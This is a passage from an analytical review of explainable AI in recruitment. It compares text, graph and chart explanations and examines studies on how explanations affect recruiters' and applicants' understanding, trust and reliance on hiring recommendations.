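Here v is the activation, u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups, so the adjustment moves every candidate to the same neutral point along u. It reduced interview gaps in the adjusted open models to below 2.5 percentage points, but also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method makes decisions fairer without explaining them, and it only covers attributes that somebody thought to look for.

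Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, imagine a tool that would use a model's internal representations to check its explanations. A reviewer would select a phrase like "limited leadership potential" and see which parts of the CV and which internal features, such as those for management experience or employment gaps, had contributed to it. The reviewer could then swap a feature between two otherwise matching CVs and see whether the assessment changed. This test is essential because a model can detect someone's gender without using it in the decision, as Huang and colleagues point out.

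The proposal is speculative and describes no working version. By its own account, current methods don't always find features that people can interpret, and tools for translating activations into words may make up descriptions. Such a tool would also need access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a screening service is unlikely to get. The employer can still test the effect of a career gap by editing CVs and running them again, as long as the vendor allows enough runs to separate that effect from noise.

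## The case for combining formats by role

In *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022) surveyed recent job applicants and found that rejected applicants want to know why they were unsuccessful and how to improve. A recruiter needs the reason but not the advice. An auditor cares about the reason only if it affects many applicants in the same way.

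No single chart or paragraph will suit readers with such different questions. An employer would do better to calculate the result once, keep a record of the calculation, and show each reader the part they need, with the rest a click away. Buying a separate explanation tool for each group might produce conflicting accounts of the same decision.

For the applicant who scored 75 in the invented shortlisting model, the record would contain the starting 50 points, the credits, the deduction, the threshold of 80, and the CV dates that the software treated as a gap. A recruiter could see one sentence, "Meets both requirements, but a 14-month career gap lowered the score from 90 to 75", with the dates highlighted in the CV. The applicant could see the same sentence, with a way to report a wrong date. The hiring manager could see that everyone on the shortlist had the same score. The auditor could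 plot all the applicants' records together, with the career gaps in colour.

Formats can also make up for one another's weaknesses, as *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) argues, although it notes that there is little research on such hybrids for lay users. Text is bad at conveying amounts. Schellingerhout points out that weights of 0.7 and 0.2 are obviously different as numbers, but a language model may turn them into "moderately high" and "fairly low", which readers easily skim past. Two bars would make the difference easy to see. A graph can show how a candidate's old job connects to a vacancy, which bars can't, but it may make little sense until a sentence explains what its lines mean.

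One applicant's SHAP scores are not enough to answer the auditor's questions or to support advice on what to change. The different views therefore need to share a model and its data, not just one set of scores.

### What each role asked for

The 2023 interviews by Schellingerhout and colleagues are the main source on what people in different recruitment roles want. The researchers spent about an hour with each of six participants, two from each role, and showed them a graph, a text and a bar chart for the same recommendations.

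All three formats came from the same weights, which the recommender assigned to the paths between a candidate and a vacancy. The researchers drew the paths as a graph and added up the weights arriving at each node to get the feature importance bars. They gave the graph to ChatGPT to summarise in words.

The candidates wanted a short text for judging a vacancy at a glance, with the travel distance, salary and minimum requirements at the top. The text they got was repetitive, hard to follow and full of database numbers for people and vacancies. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote it, and a current language model would probably do better. The graph gave the candidates a better idea of the model's reasoning, and this made them doubt some of its recommendations.

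The recruiters also preferred text and wanted potential deal-breakers, such as commuting time, to come first, but they disagreed about length. One wanted plenty to talk about on the phone, since a recruiter has to persuade both the candidate and the company, while the other thought three paragraphs of three sentences each would be enough. They would still check the CV and the vacancy themselves, but would move a match to the top of their list if the explanation was sensible. They expected to use the graph only occasionally, for example to defend a decision to a supervisor or to tell a client whether the system had considered a particular skill.

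The company representatives liked the simplified graph best. One had to read the text four times to work out the path that the graph showed directly. However, the text for companies was more abstract than the text for candidates, which may partly explain why the representatives preferred the graph.

Nobody found the bar chart sufficient by itself, but people could imagine using it to support another format. The company representatives thought it could help them check that the model had ignored irrelevant details, or show them which parts of the text to concentrate on. The researchers used these answers to work out a layout for each role.

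| Role | Main explanation | Support | Available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Short text, with travel distance, salary and minimum requirements easy to find | Bar chart, colour-matched to the text | Longer text; graph |
| Recruiter | Short text, with deal-breakers and the main arguments | Bar chart, colour-matched to the text | Fuller text with more talking points; graph |
| Company representative | Simplified graph | Text, with a bar chart of feature types to guide reading | Exact values and other details |

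With two people per role, we can't tell whether a preference came from the role or the person. The researchers suspect that experience with charts mattered more than job title or knowledge of AI. One candidate knew a lot about AI but preferred text, while both company representatives preferred the graph despite not having a strong background in AI. The layouts look reasonable as defaults, but a recruiter who likes graphs should be able to put the graph first.

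### The 2024 experiment

For their experiment with real and random explanations, Schellingerhout and colleagues put the three formats into one working interface. The 30 participants, ten from each role, could switch each format on or off. They looked at five recommendations and chose the best, thinking aloud as they did so. This took just over five minutes on average.

Everyone did this twice, in random order, once with explanations based on the model's real attention weights and once with weights the software had shuffled. The graph, the bars and the ChatGPT text all came from that round's weights.

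Preferences were much the same as in 2023. Candidates and recruiters relied mainly on the text, and three participants never looked at the pictures. The company representatives were more divided about the graph than before, and often had to read the text to understand it. Only a few people used the bar chart, mostly to find the most important parts of the text. People sometimes used one format to make sense of another, as advocates of combining them would hope.

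But the real explanations did not lead to better choices. The table gives the result with real explanations first, then the result with random ones.

| Measure (real / random) | Candidates | Recruiters | Company representatives | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, 0 to 3 | 0.90 / 1.10 | 1.40 / 1.80 | 0.80 / 1.10 | 1.03 / 1.33 |
| Seconds to decide | 230 / 262 | 282 / 299 | 480 / 539 | 330 / 366 |
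| Transparency, 1 to 10 | 7.80 / 7.60 | 7.20 / 6.70 | 7.30 / 7.05 | 7.43 / 7.12 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 10 | 7.55 / 7.30 | 6.45 / 5.85 | 7.05 / 6.80 | 7.02 / 6.65 |
| Trust, 1 to 10 | 7.39 / 7.02 | 5.55 / 5.35 | 7.00 / 6.70 | 6.65 / 6.36 |

The researchers tested each role separately and found no significant differences, although the pattern was the same in all three.

Participants' comments during the task reveal more than the averages. Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose experience resembled the vacancy. The real explanation gave this experience the most weight and the random one gave it less than average, but participants described it as the model's main argument in both rounds. They had picked out the facts they found convincing and ignored the weights.

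### Why the experiment settles so little

It would be easy to conclude that explanations in three formats are no better than noise, but the experiment can't support that.

Participants saw the same five recommendations in both rounds, and all but seven people kept their earlier choice. The averages correspond to 31 points with real explanations and 40 with random ones, so the nine-point gap comes entirely from those seven people. Two or three different choices could have eliminated it. The repetition also made the timings harder to interpret, because people decided faster in whichever round came second.

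The groups were small, and the researchers used a statistical test for separate groups even though each person took part in both rounds. A test that compared each person's results across the two rounds would probably have been more sensitive.

The "correct" answers are doubtful too. They came from records on Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, such as whether the two sides had looked at each other's details or agreed a match. A suitable candidate might never have seen the vacancy. If the best of the five recommendations scored three points, the next two scored two and one, and the others scored zero, someone choosing at random would average 1.2. Participants averaged about that in both rounds, although the recruiters scored highest. Either the participants were bad at the task, which seems unlikely for ten professional recruiters and ten people who hire, or the site's records are a poor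 measure of who suits a job.

The random explanations had shuffled weights but kept the same facts as the real ones, so both texts mentioned the same skills and jobs and differed in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important". Most participants relied on the text, where the difference was hardest to see. Those who focused on the bars or the graph noticed more of a difference and rated the real explanations as slightly more useful. The experiment therefore tested whether accurate weights help people who already have the relevant facts, and for most participants they seem not to.

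Everyone had access to all three formats, and nobody worked with only the text or with no explanation. The results therefore can't show whether three formats are better than one, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on combining them.

### Healthy friction

Schellingerhout and colleagues think the random explanations had an accidental advantage because the shuffled weights were fairly even, so participants could always find some support for the choice they had already made. The real weights were often lopsided, with one path getting more than 0.9, and sometimes pointed to a different candidate than the one the participant had in mind. The researchers call this resistance "healthy friction", which gives people a reason to reconsider without pushing them to agree.

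They conclude that designers should help people make up their own minds about a recommendation and stop trying to persuade them that it is right. They suggest listing each candidate's strongest points and main drawbacks, and highlighting both in the CV. The reader would then choose which to take into account. Hard requirements, such as a minimum level of education, would be separate from preferences.

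For the applicant who scored 75, a recruiter would see the certificate and experience on one side and the career gap on the other, each linked to a line in the CV. The recruiter would have to decide whether the gap mattered for this job, which the total score alone would not prompt them to do.

The experiment offers little evidence that this friction was healthy. To the extent that real explanations changed people's choices, they made them worse, at least by Zhaopin's records. The participant who was misled by the thicker lines in the graph eventually gave in. A list of drawbacks might work better, because it would show which points counted against a match. Some participants had assumed that the five options were the system's top five, so they read every argument as a recommendation.

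Friction also takes time, and it doesn't help an applicant whose file nobody opens. In the ICO's example, a list of strengths could slow the manager down only if they opened the red-rated files.

### Three systems that combine formats

Later systems have gone further in building the different views into the software. They differ most in how they keep those views consistent.

OKRA, the job recommender that Schellingerhout and colleagues published in 2025, treats the two sides of a match as separate questions. It calculates one score for how well the job suits the candidate and another for how well the candidate suits the employer, each between −100 and 100. It then combines them using the harmonic mean, which for two positive scores a and b is:

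2ab / (a + b)

If a job scores 90 for how well it suits the candidate, but the candidate scores only 10 for how well they suit the employer, the ordinary average is 50 and the harmonic mean is 18. The harmonic mean stays closer to the low score, which is appropriate because there is no point in recommending a job to someone who has almost no chance of getting it. A single explanation of the 18 would confuse both sides. The candidate needs to know that the employer's side lowered the score, and OKRA has separate weights for each side, which make this explanation possible.

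Separating the sides also seems to improve the recommendations. On a recruitment company's data, a version without the role-specific layers scored 0.68 for the quality of its top ten recommendations, compared with 0.77 for the full system. On the Zhaopin data, the scores were 0.64 and 0.85. These results give some reason to model the roles separately even if nobody reads the explanations.

OKRA's explanations come from the same network as its scores, but they can still leave out parts of a CV. Because of hardware limits, the language model reads only the first 96 tokens (word fragments) of each CV, which is a short paragraph. A qualification further down can affect the score only if it also appears in the structured data.

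GESA (Shah, Dhondiyal and colleagues, 2025), a system for hiring, university admissions and volunteer placements, varies its explanations by level of detail instead of by side of the match. Managers get a summary of the main reasons. Other readers can get a full breakdown based on SHAP values, a comparison with other qualified candidates, or an account of what an unsuccessful candidate would need to change.

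It is less clear how these levels would stay consistent. SHAP values can break down one candidate's score for a role, but GESA makes its final selection by balancing merit, diversity and preferences across all candidates. Someone could improve their score and still lose the place because the rest of the pool had changed. A correct breakdown of a score could therefore lead to wrong advice unless the system reran the whole selection.

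Shah and colleagues list a user study of comprehensibility among their measures but report no results from it. In their evaluation, people overrode 8.7% of recommendations when the system included SHAP explanations and 18.9% when it did not. The share of correct matches in the top three was almost identical, at 94.5% with explanations and 94.3% without. The researchers interpret the fall in overrides as a sign of trust, but if the recommendations were no better, it could equally mean that people were correcting fewer mistakes. The figures also come from artificial candidate profiles, and the researchers do not identify who overrode the recommendations.

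*JobMatchAI* has the clearest method for keeping formats consistent. The system first calculates six factor scores and their weighted total. By default, skills count for 35%, experience for 25%, location for 15%, salary and semantic similarity for 10% each, and company preferences for 5%. Job seekers see the six scores next to each vacancy and can explore a graph of related skills. A language model then writes the explanation from the scores and the graph connections, without access to the CV or the job advertisement, so it can't raise a score or draw new reasons from those documents.

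In an audit of 95 of these explanations, the developers found no unsupported claims. In 86 of the 91 cases where a factor scored below 0.5 out of 1, the text mentioned a weakness. But only 67 of the 95 explanations named the factor that contributed most to the total. The rate was 94% for strong matches and under 60% for medium and weak ones. Explanations of medium and weak matches usually left the factor out because they focused on what was wrong. That may be what a job seeker wants to read about a weak match, but in those cases anyone comparing the text with the scores would find the largest contribution missing from the text.

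The more serious problem arises before scoring, when the software extracts skills from CVs. In a test on 45 CVs, about 94% of the skills it reported were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills that were there. If it misses a candidate's bookkeeping experience, the skill score, the graph and the text will all leave it out. A reader could easily mistake the three matching formats for independent evidence, although they all use the same extracted skills. JobMatchAI also displays the extracted profile for the user to check. This may be the most useful explanation in the system, because job seekers know best which of their skills are missing.

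Twenty people tried JobMatchAI, 15 of them looking for work. They rated the explanations 4.17 out of 5 for helpfulness and the adjustable weights 3.83. None were recruiters, and they had no other version to compare it with.

| System | What it combines | How it keeps the formats consistent | Tests of the explanations with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKRA | Positive and negative graph weights, for the candidate's side and the employer's | One network produces the scores and the weights | None |
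| GESA | SHAP values, with summary, detailed, comparative and counterfactual explanations | Shared SHAP values, but no described check between levels | No comprehension results; override rates only |
| JobMatchAI | Factor scores, a skills graph and text | The language model receives only calculated scores and graph evidence | Ratings from 20 people, with no recruiters and no comparison |

### Too much to read

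Each added format gives recruiters more to read, and they are often short of time. Some participants in the 2024 experiment already found the interface overwhelming. Partly for this reason, the researchers decided against adding an explanation of why one candidate ranked above another.

Research on whether more explanation increases mental effort is mixed, and most of it comes from outside employment. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care, warns that too much detail can add to the effort, while short and relevant explanations are most likely to reduce it. By contrast, participants in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), an experiment with 213 people, reported lower mental demand once they had an explanation, whether it was a picture, a set of rules or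 text. But the experiment compared these formats with one another, so its results don't show what would happen if people got all three.

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Explaining AI Without Code*. They gave 20 people three explanations of a model: a ranking of its most important inputs, a curve showing how its predictions changed with one input, and SHAP values for a single case. Half worked through the explanations one at a time, and the other half generated and analysed them together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with ten people in each, only a large difference would have been detectable. Beginners tended to be happier with the explanations, while experts were more likely to find them incomplete.

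That split is a reason to keep the first screen simple and let people ask for more detail. The software could also add detail automatically when it would be useful. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes a system that explains only its chosen answer when its confidence is high and adds an explanation of the runner-up when its confidence is low. A recruitment tool could do the same when two candidates have nearly equal scores. The survey found little research on how and when to combine formats.

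More explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people tended to become more confident in a wrong prediction as the amount of explanation increased. If the same happens in hiring, a chart and a graph that support a mistaken written explanation could mislead people more than the written explanation alone.

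### When the formats disagree

Two formats can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct. Suppose the applicant who scored 75 gets a bar chart that uses the baseline of 50, along with the sentence "A career gap kept this application off the shortlist." The longest bar in the chart is for the certificate, at +25. The applicant could reasonably wonder whether the certificate or the gap mattered more.

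The chart and the sentence use different baselines, which can confuse readers even when everything is calculated from one record. Designers also have to use the same baseline throughout or label the different ones clearly.

Formats based on different explanation methods can also give conflicting accounts of the model. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) argues that these conflicts can be useful if the explanations are faithful, since they can reveal that a model is unstable and give an auditor somewhere to start. Auditors should therefore see the conflicts, while a rejected applicant mainly needs one account that the employer is prepared to defend. The employer should keep a copy of each explanation and record who saw it.

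Tailoring explanations to roles makes it harder for people to discuss a decision together. Bauer and colleagues wanted counsellors and job seekers to talk over an explanation, which is awkward if one is looking at a graph and the other has two sentences. The simplest remedy is to let each of them open the other's view. This won't always be possible in recruitment because, as Schellingerhout and colleagues point out, some of the relevant facts may be confidential. For example, the recruiter but not the applicant may be allowed to see a path that reaches a vacancy through another candidate's work history.

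## Whether explanations improve understanding

Advocates of explanations usually cite ratings, in which people who get an explanation tend to call the system clearer and say they trust it more. Sceptics rely on tests, which often show that people drew wrong conclusions from an explanation they liked. Both findings can be true, because ratings measure how well people feel they understand and tests measure what they can correctly work out.

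Suppose a recruiter reads that the applicant who scored 75 in the invented shortlisting model "meets both requirements but has a career gap of over a year". This explanation doesn't mention that two more years' experience would not have put the applicant on the shortlist, that no one with a long gap can reach it, or that you can't tell whether people with gaps do the job any worse. The recruiter could get all three points wrong and still give the explanation full marks for clarity.

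In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), a study of an AI system that explains hiring decisions to job seekers, most participants said they trusted the system because it showed how their profile matched the job. Those who felt more able to act on its advice also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is the maximum). However, participants also trusted the system more when its assessment agreed with their own, so an applicant who overrates their CV might put the most trust in an explanation that is wrong in the same way.

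Researchers have doubted such ratings for some time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people's ratings did not predict how well they performed on decision tasks. It also cites a 2023 warning by Byrne about the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a process or device.

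### The experiment with HR managers

Kalff and Simbeck measured both kinds of understanding in the same 410 HR managers in Germany. They started from screenshots that a vendor uses to advertise a CV-screening tool. In one, the top candidate has an A grade but a much lower skill match than the people ranked below, and nothing on the screen explains why. Most of the advertised AI dashboards they examined did not state that AI had produced the results.

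The researchers built a simplified version with three invented applicants, showing each one's rank, name and skill match. Every manager judged this plain dashboard first. Each then saw it again with one of three additions, chosen at random:

- "Important features" listed what had influenced each applicant's rank, such as expected salary and work experience for the person in first place, but not how strongly each factor counted.
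- "What if?" gave counterfactuals, for example that the applicant in third place would come first with five more years' experience.
- "Ranking criteria" gave the general rules, which were more than five years' experience, an expected salary below €50,000 and additional qualifications.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, understandable and useful each dashboard was, and how well they could act on it. The average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. These gains were small but statistically significant.

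For the test, managers judged five statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills" and "The data foundation is known." They could answer yes, no or "you can't tell", which was correct if the dashboard did not show whether the statement was true. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after each addition, broken down by the managers' AI literacy.

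| AI literacy | Important features | Counterfactuals | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Random guessing among the three options would average 1.67, so managers who saw the ranking criteria did only a little better than chance.

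The ranking criteria produced the clearest difference between how well people felt they understood and how well they did on the test. Managers with medium AI literacy raised their rating of the dashboard by about half a point, the largest gain in any group, but their test score fell by about the same amount.

Kalff and Simbeck think that detailed criteria overwhelmed people, but three short lines don't seem like a lot to take in. The rules may instead have encouraged managers to guess about individuals. A manager who reads that long experience counts may assume that the second-placed applicant has less of it than the first, when the difference could be salary. "You can't tell" would still be the right answer, but the manager would no longer choose it. A recruiter who knew the criteria for the invented shortlist could make the same mistake by assuming that a rejected applicant lacked the certificate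 or the experience. The researchers report total scores, not which statements people got wrong, so it is hard to choose between these two possibilities.

The poor result for counterfactuals is easier to discount. It was significant only for managers with low AI literacy, and barely so (p = 0.031). The researchers made nine such comparisons, and even if none of the additions had any effect, at least one comparison would look significant roughly one time in three. The drop with ranking criteria is more convincing because it occurred at all three levels of literacy.

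The test may also have suited counterfactuals poorly. The example statements concern the applicants as they are, while a counterfactual describes what would happen if one of them were different. A manager could fully understand that five more years' experience would put someone first without being able to say whose skills were more suitable. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that reasoning about a hypothetical situation takes more effort than reading a direct reason, which may also be true. A rejected applicant deciding whether to reapply wants the information a counterfactual gives, so this experiment is weak evidence against giving applicants counterfactuals.

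### The gain from important features

The rise from 1.98 to 3.35 is by far the biggest effect in the experiment. It could mean that a simple list of factors works well for people who know about AI, but the score of 1.98 is suspiciously low. Every group saw the same plain dashboard, and this group scored lowest on it. The other two groups with high AI literacy scored 2.29 and 2.48.

Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and say that group may have been systematically biased. The three experimental groups had similar AI literacy, and their scores on the plain dashboard did not differ significantly overall, so the low figure may be due to chance in the random assignment. A group that starts unusually low by chance will tend to improve on a second attempt, whatever it is shown.

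If these managers had started at about 2.4, like the others with high literacy, they would have gained just under one point instead of nearly 1.4, which would still be substantial. Their final score of 3.35 was also the highest in the experiment, so the low baseline probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Another problem is that everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so any change in scores could partly reflect practice, boredom or having already answered questions. A group that saw the plain dashboard twice would have shown how much scores change without an explanation. Without such a group, it is risky to say that ranking criteria reduced understanding by half a point, or that important features had no effect on managers with low literacy.

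Comparing the three additions with each other is safer, because all of them came second. Managers shown important features did better relative to their starting point than those shown ranking criteria. The gap between the two groups' changes was about 0.3 points at low literacy, 0.7 at medium and 1.8 at high, although the low baseline inflates the last figure. An employer choosing between these two additions therefore has some reason to pick important features, even without knowing whether either helps.

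### What AI literacy measured

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to understand and assess AI systems. Kalff and Simbeck measured it by asking managers how far they agreed with 15 statements beginning "I can", such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions" and "I can name weaknesses of artificial intelligence." They divided the scale into three equal intervals, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group.

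Managers who rated their AI literacy highly may know a lot about AI, or they may just be confident. On the plain dashboard, these managers did worst in all three experimental groups, which suggests that confidence played a large part in their ratings. Managers with low self-assessed literacy averaged between 2.70 and 2.93, while no high-literacy group averaged above 2.48.

The researchers interpret this as overconfidence. Managers who had used similar tools may instead have answered from experience, for instance assuming that a higher rank meant better skills, when they should have said they couldn't tell. Either way, the "high literacy" label is a poor predictor of who will read a dashboard correctly.

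The experiment therefore can't show that training managers in AI would help them benefit from feature importance. Nobody received training, and the managers who gained most may differ from the others in ways that a course wouldn't change. The experiment does suggest that asking staff afterwards whether they feel able to explain how AI makes decisions would be a bad way to judge such a course, because they might say yes even if their reading of the dashboard had got no better, or even worse.

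Managers with medium or high self-reported AI literacy gave significantly higher ratings after each addition, but those with low literacy did not. The low-literacy group's test scores also fell after all three additions, although only two of the drops were statistically significant. These results are some evidence against the view that explanations mainly help beginners.

The managers did not read CVs, choose anyone to interview or make a hiring decision, and the dashboard was a drawing with no working model behind it. The test measured how well people interpret a screen at first sight. Someone who did badly might still choose good candidates by reading their files, and people might learn to interpret the screen after a few weeks of use. Kalff and Simbeck leave the effect of repeated use to future research.

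### Explaining a faulty job match

Hannibal and Bauer avoided the problem of a fixed order in *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* by giving different people different explanations. Their online experiment used an invented recommender called JobMatcher. Participants saw a job match with trust violations, meaning faults that could give them reason to trust the system less, and the researchers varied the explanations of these faults.

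The explanations had limited effect on trust in JobMatcher or understanding of the match. The result for understanding fits most of the HR managers' test scores, but the managers gave higher trust ratings. Trust may have differed because Hannibal and Bauer explained a recommendation that had gone wrong. An applicant who learns why a system recommended an unsuitable job may appreciate the honesty but still not want to use the system.

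Hannibal and Bauer also question what the trust ratings measured. People differ in how much agency they attribute to AI, and the researchers found that this made trust harder to measure. They argue that research also needs to address the moral side of trust. A single rating may not show that someone trusts a system to calculate correctly but not to treat people decently.

### The Austrian algorithm in three formats

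Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, took a broader view of understanding. They explained the Austrian employment service's profiling algorithm to 30 people recruited in places such as cafés, a car repair garage and an employment agency's office. Five worked for the employment service or a similar institution, and five were looking for work.

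Everyone followed a fictional job seeker, Hannah, through the same flowchart. In it, the system recorded her personal attributes and compared her with a "standard group" of young men with secondary education. The system added up the resulting weights and converted the total into her percentage chance of finding work in the short term. A different model calculated her long-term chance. Simple rules then put her in the middle group, and an employee confirmed the result.

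The researchers gave everyone the same information in one of three ways. Ten people read written comments on slides, ten listened to a researcher and could interrupt with questions, and ten clicked buttons on a web page to reveal short descriptions. The reading and clicking groups could ask questions only at the end.

Participants then looked at three more job seekers, suggested support for them and estimated their chances of finding work. After learning what the algorithm and the employee had decided, they discussed whether each decision was fair. They also had to explain how the algorithm would handle the case of a woman with care duties and why it would rate a similar man without those duties higher.

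Schmude and colleagues checked the answers for six signs of understanding instead of scoring them numerically. The signs came from a framework by the education researchers Wiggins and McTighe: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathising and reflecting on oneself. Nobody showed all six, but several people combined up to four in one answer. Everyone could say something about fairness, although the quality of the reasoning varied a lot. One car mechanic who had read the slides called a classification fair "because I was of the same opinion". As with the job seekers who trusted an assessment that matched their own, agreeing with the output didn't require understanding it.

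The format had only a limited effect on which signs appeared. People who read the slides had more trouble understanding, and several complained about the amount of text. Those who talked with the researcher spoke more, and interpreted, empathised and reflected more often. Of the 20 people in the talking and clicking groups, only one would have preferred text.

The advantage of conversation is weak evidence for the format because the groups were small and quite different. Based on the ages listed in the paper, the conversation group averaged about 50, compared with 33 for the readers and 34 for those who clicked. The conversation group also included three of the five employment-service staff and at least three of the five job seekers. The researchers found that job seekers were more likely to respond with empathy, so the makeup of the group could explain some of the apparent effect of the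 format. People who talk more also have more opportunities to show any of the six signs.

Memory also affected the results, because participants could not look back at the explanation while doing the tasks. Those with less education had more trouble remembering it. A counsellor at work could presumably reopen the explanation, so text explanations might work better in practice than they did in the study.

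Still, conversation let participants ask questions that the flowchart could not answer, an advantage that a score would not measure. They asked about the choice of young men as the standard group and where discrimination begins. They asked few factual questions, mostly about details such as how much a degree counted. Some people thought that a calculation could be neither fair nor unfair because it was objective. Schmude and colleagues conclude that people may need an explanation of what fairness means for an algorithm as well as how the algorithm works.

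### Effects of format and content

The three additions in the HR experiment were all a few written words in an extra column, so the differences between them come mainly from their content. Important features gave reasons for each applicant's position, while ranking criteria gave general rules, and managers had to work out how these applied to the three people on the screen.

General explanations can still work. The Austrian flowchart also described the whole process, and most participants could use it to discuss new cases. But it followed an example from start to finish, and participants could ask questions. A list of criteria might work better if the dashboard showed which ones each applicant met. The applicant on 75, for example, would have ticks beside the certificate and the experience, and a cross beside the career gap.

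The Austrian study gave every group the same content, so differences in its results are better evidence about format, although the groups themselves also differed. Everyone saw the flowchart, including those given the "textual" format. Participants who clicked buttons also had to read, but they had fewer difficulties than those who read slides. Being able to open one piece of text at a time may have mattered more than whether the explanation used words or pictures. An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019), which Schmude and colleagues cite, also found that interactive interfaces improved understanding.

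*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) compared visual and text explanations more directly, in a system that recommends videos and articles to students. The 54 participants tried both formats in random order, with the same information in each. The visual version used coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely an item matched the topics a student had not understood. The text version gave the same percentages in sentences and lists.

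Participants rated the visual and text versions about equally for transparency and for how much control they felt they had, but they trusted the visual one more and were more satisfied with it. The format therefore changed trust without clearly changing how well people felt they understood the system. The study did not test what they actually understood. The comparison was also a little unfair to text, because the researchers kept the content identical by listing every key phrase with its percentages, whereas a person writing an explanation would normally pick out the few that mattered.

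The format people prefer is not always the one they understand best. Szymanski and colleagues (2021), as cited by Ain and colleagues, found that users preferred visual explanations but lay users performed better with textual ones. In the Austrian study, by contrast, people both disliked the textual explanations and struggled with them. Because these findings conflict, an employer can't assume that either format will be understood better. It would have to test both on its own recruiters or applicants, using questions with right answers.

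Changing the format also can't add information that the explanation leaves out. None of the three SHAP charts in the house-price experiments could show people what would happen if a feature changed. For the applicant on 75, telling the recruiter that nobody with a long gap can reach the shortlist would help more than replacing a waterfall chart with a paragraph.

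## Whether explanations improve oversight and trust calibration

The HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study often misread the explanations they saw, but someone who misreads an explanation may still catch a faulty recommendation. Researchers studying oversight therefore have to look at whether people act differently on correct and faulty recommendations.

In theory, giving reasons for a recommendation makes its errors easier to find. A recruiter who sees only a score of 75 from the invented shortlisting model doesn't know what to check, but if the explanation mentions the career gap, they can check the dates in the CV.

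The opposing argument is that people rarely check. A recruiter with 200 files left may take the same explanation as a sign that the software assessed the application properly, and reject the applicant more readily than if they had seen only the number. The reasons given for wrong recommendations can sound just as sensible, so explanations would make bad advice more persuasive as well as good advice. The recruitment experiment in which random explanations did about as well as real ones gives this argument some support.

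### Accuracy and errors caught

An explanation can make decisions more accurate while making oversight worse. Suppose a recruiter makes a yes-or-no decision on each of 100 applications, with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them. When the advice is wrong, the recruiter decides correctly by rejecting it.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 64 | 76 |
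| Rejects right advice | 16 | 4 |
| Follows wrong advice | 8 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, the recruiter catches only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 12, so overreliance doubles from 40% of the wrong recommendations to 80%. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that explanations raised accuracy by four percentage points. The recruiter now gets 80 decisions right, the same number as if they had approved everything unread, so the review adds no accuracy and hardly serves the purpose of the AI Act's oversight duties.

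Whether the change pays off depends on how good the advice is. The recruiter became 15 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 40 points more likely to follow wrong advice. If p is the share of advice that is right, accuracy changes by this many points:

15p − 40(1 − p)

This is positive only if the advice is right more than about 73% of the time. If it were right half the time, the same habits would lower correct decisions from 70 in 100 to between 57 and 58. An employer also has to check whom the extra errors affect. Even with an overall gain of four points, the eight additional mistakes that get through could all affect people with career gaps.

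*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which doesn't measure whether people had learned to tell good advice from bad. Counting how often people follow wrong advice is better, but the count may include mistakes a recruiter would have made without the AI.

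Most researchers now avoid this problem by asking participants for a decision both before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. They can then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

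Suppose the recruiter's first decision was right in 60 of the 80 cases with right advice and in 14 of the 20 with wrong advice, and that they never change a decision that matches the AI's advice. Without explanations, they accept 4 of the 20 useful corrections (20%) and reject 12 of the 14 harmful ones (86%). With explanations, they accept 16 of the 20 useful corrections (80%) but reject only 4 of the 14 harmful ones (29%). Six of the eight wrong recommendations they followed without explanations matched mistakes they had already made.

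Explanations would improve oversight if they raised one of these rates without lowering the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which feature importance made people more likely to adopt correct advice and no less likely to override incorrect advice. But it also cites a meta-analysis that found no extra benefit from explanations over showing the AI's prediction alone. Raees and Papangelis likewise list feature-based explanations among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. Nearly all the experiments in their review used people with no special expertise in the task, so recruiters might do better, or at least differently.

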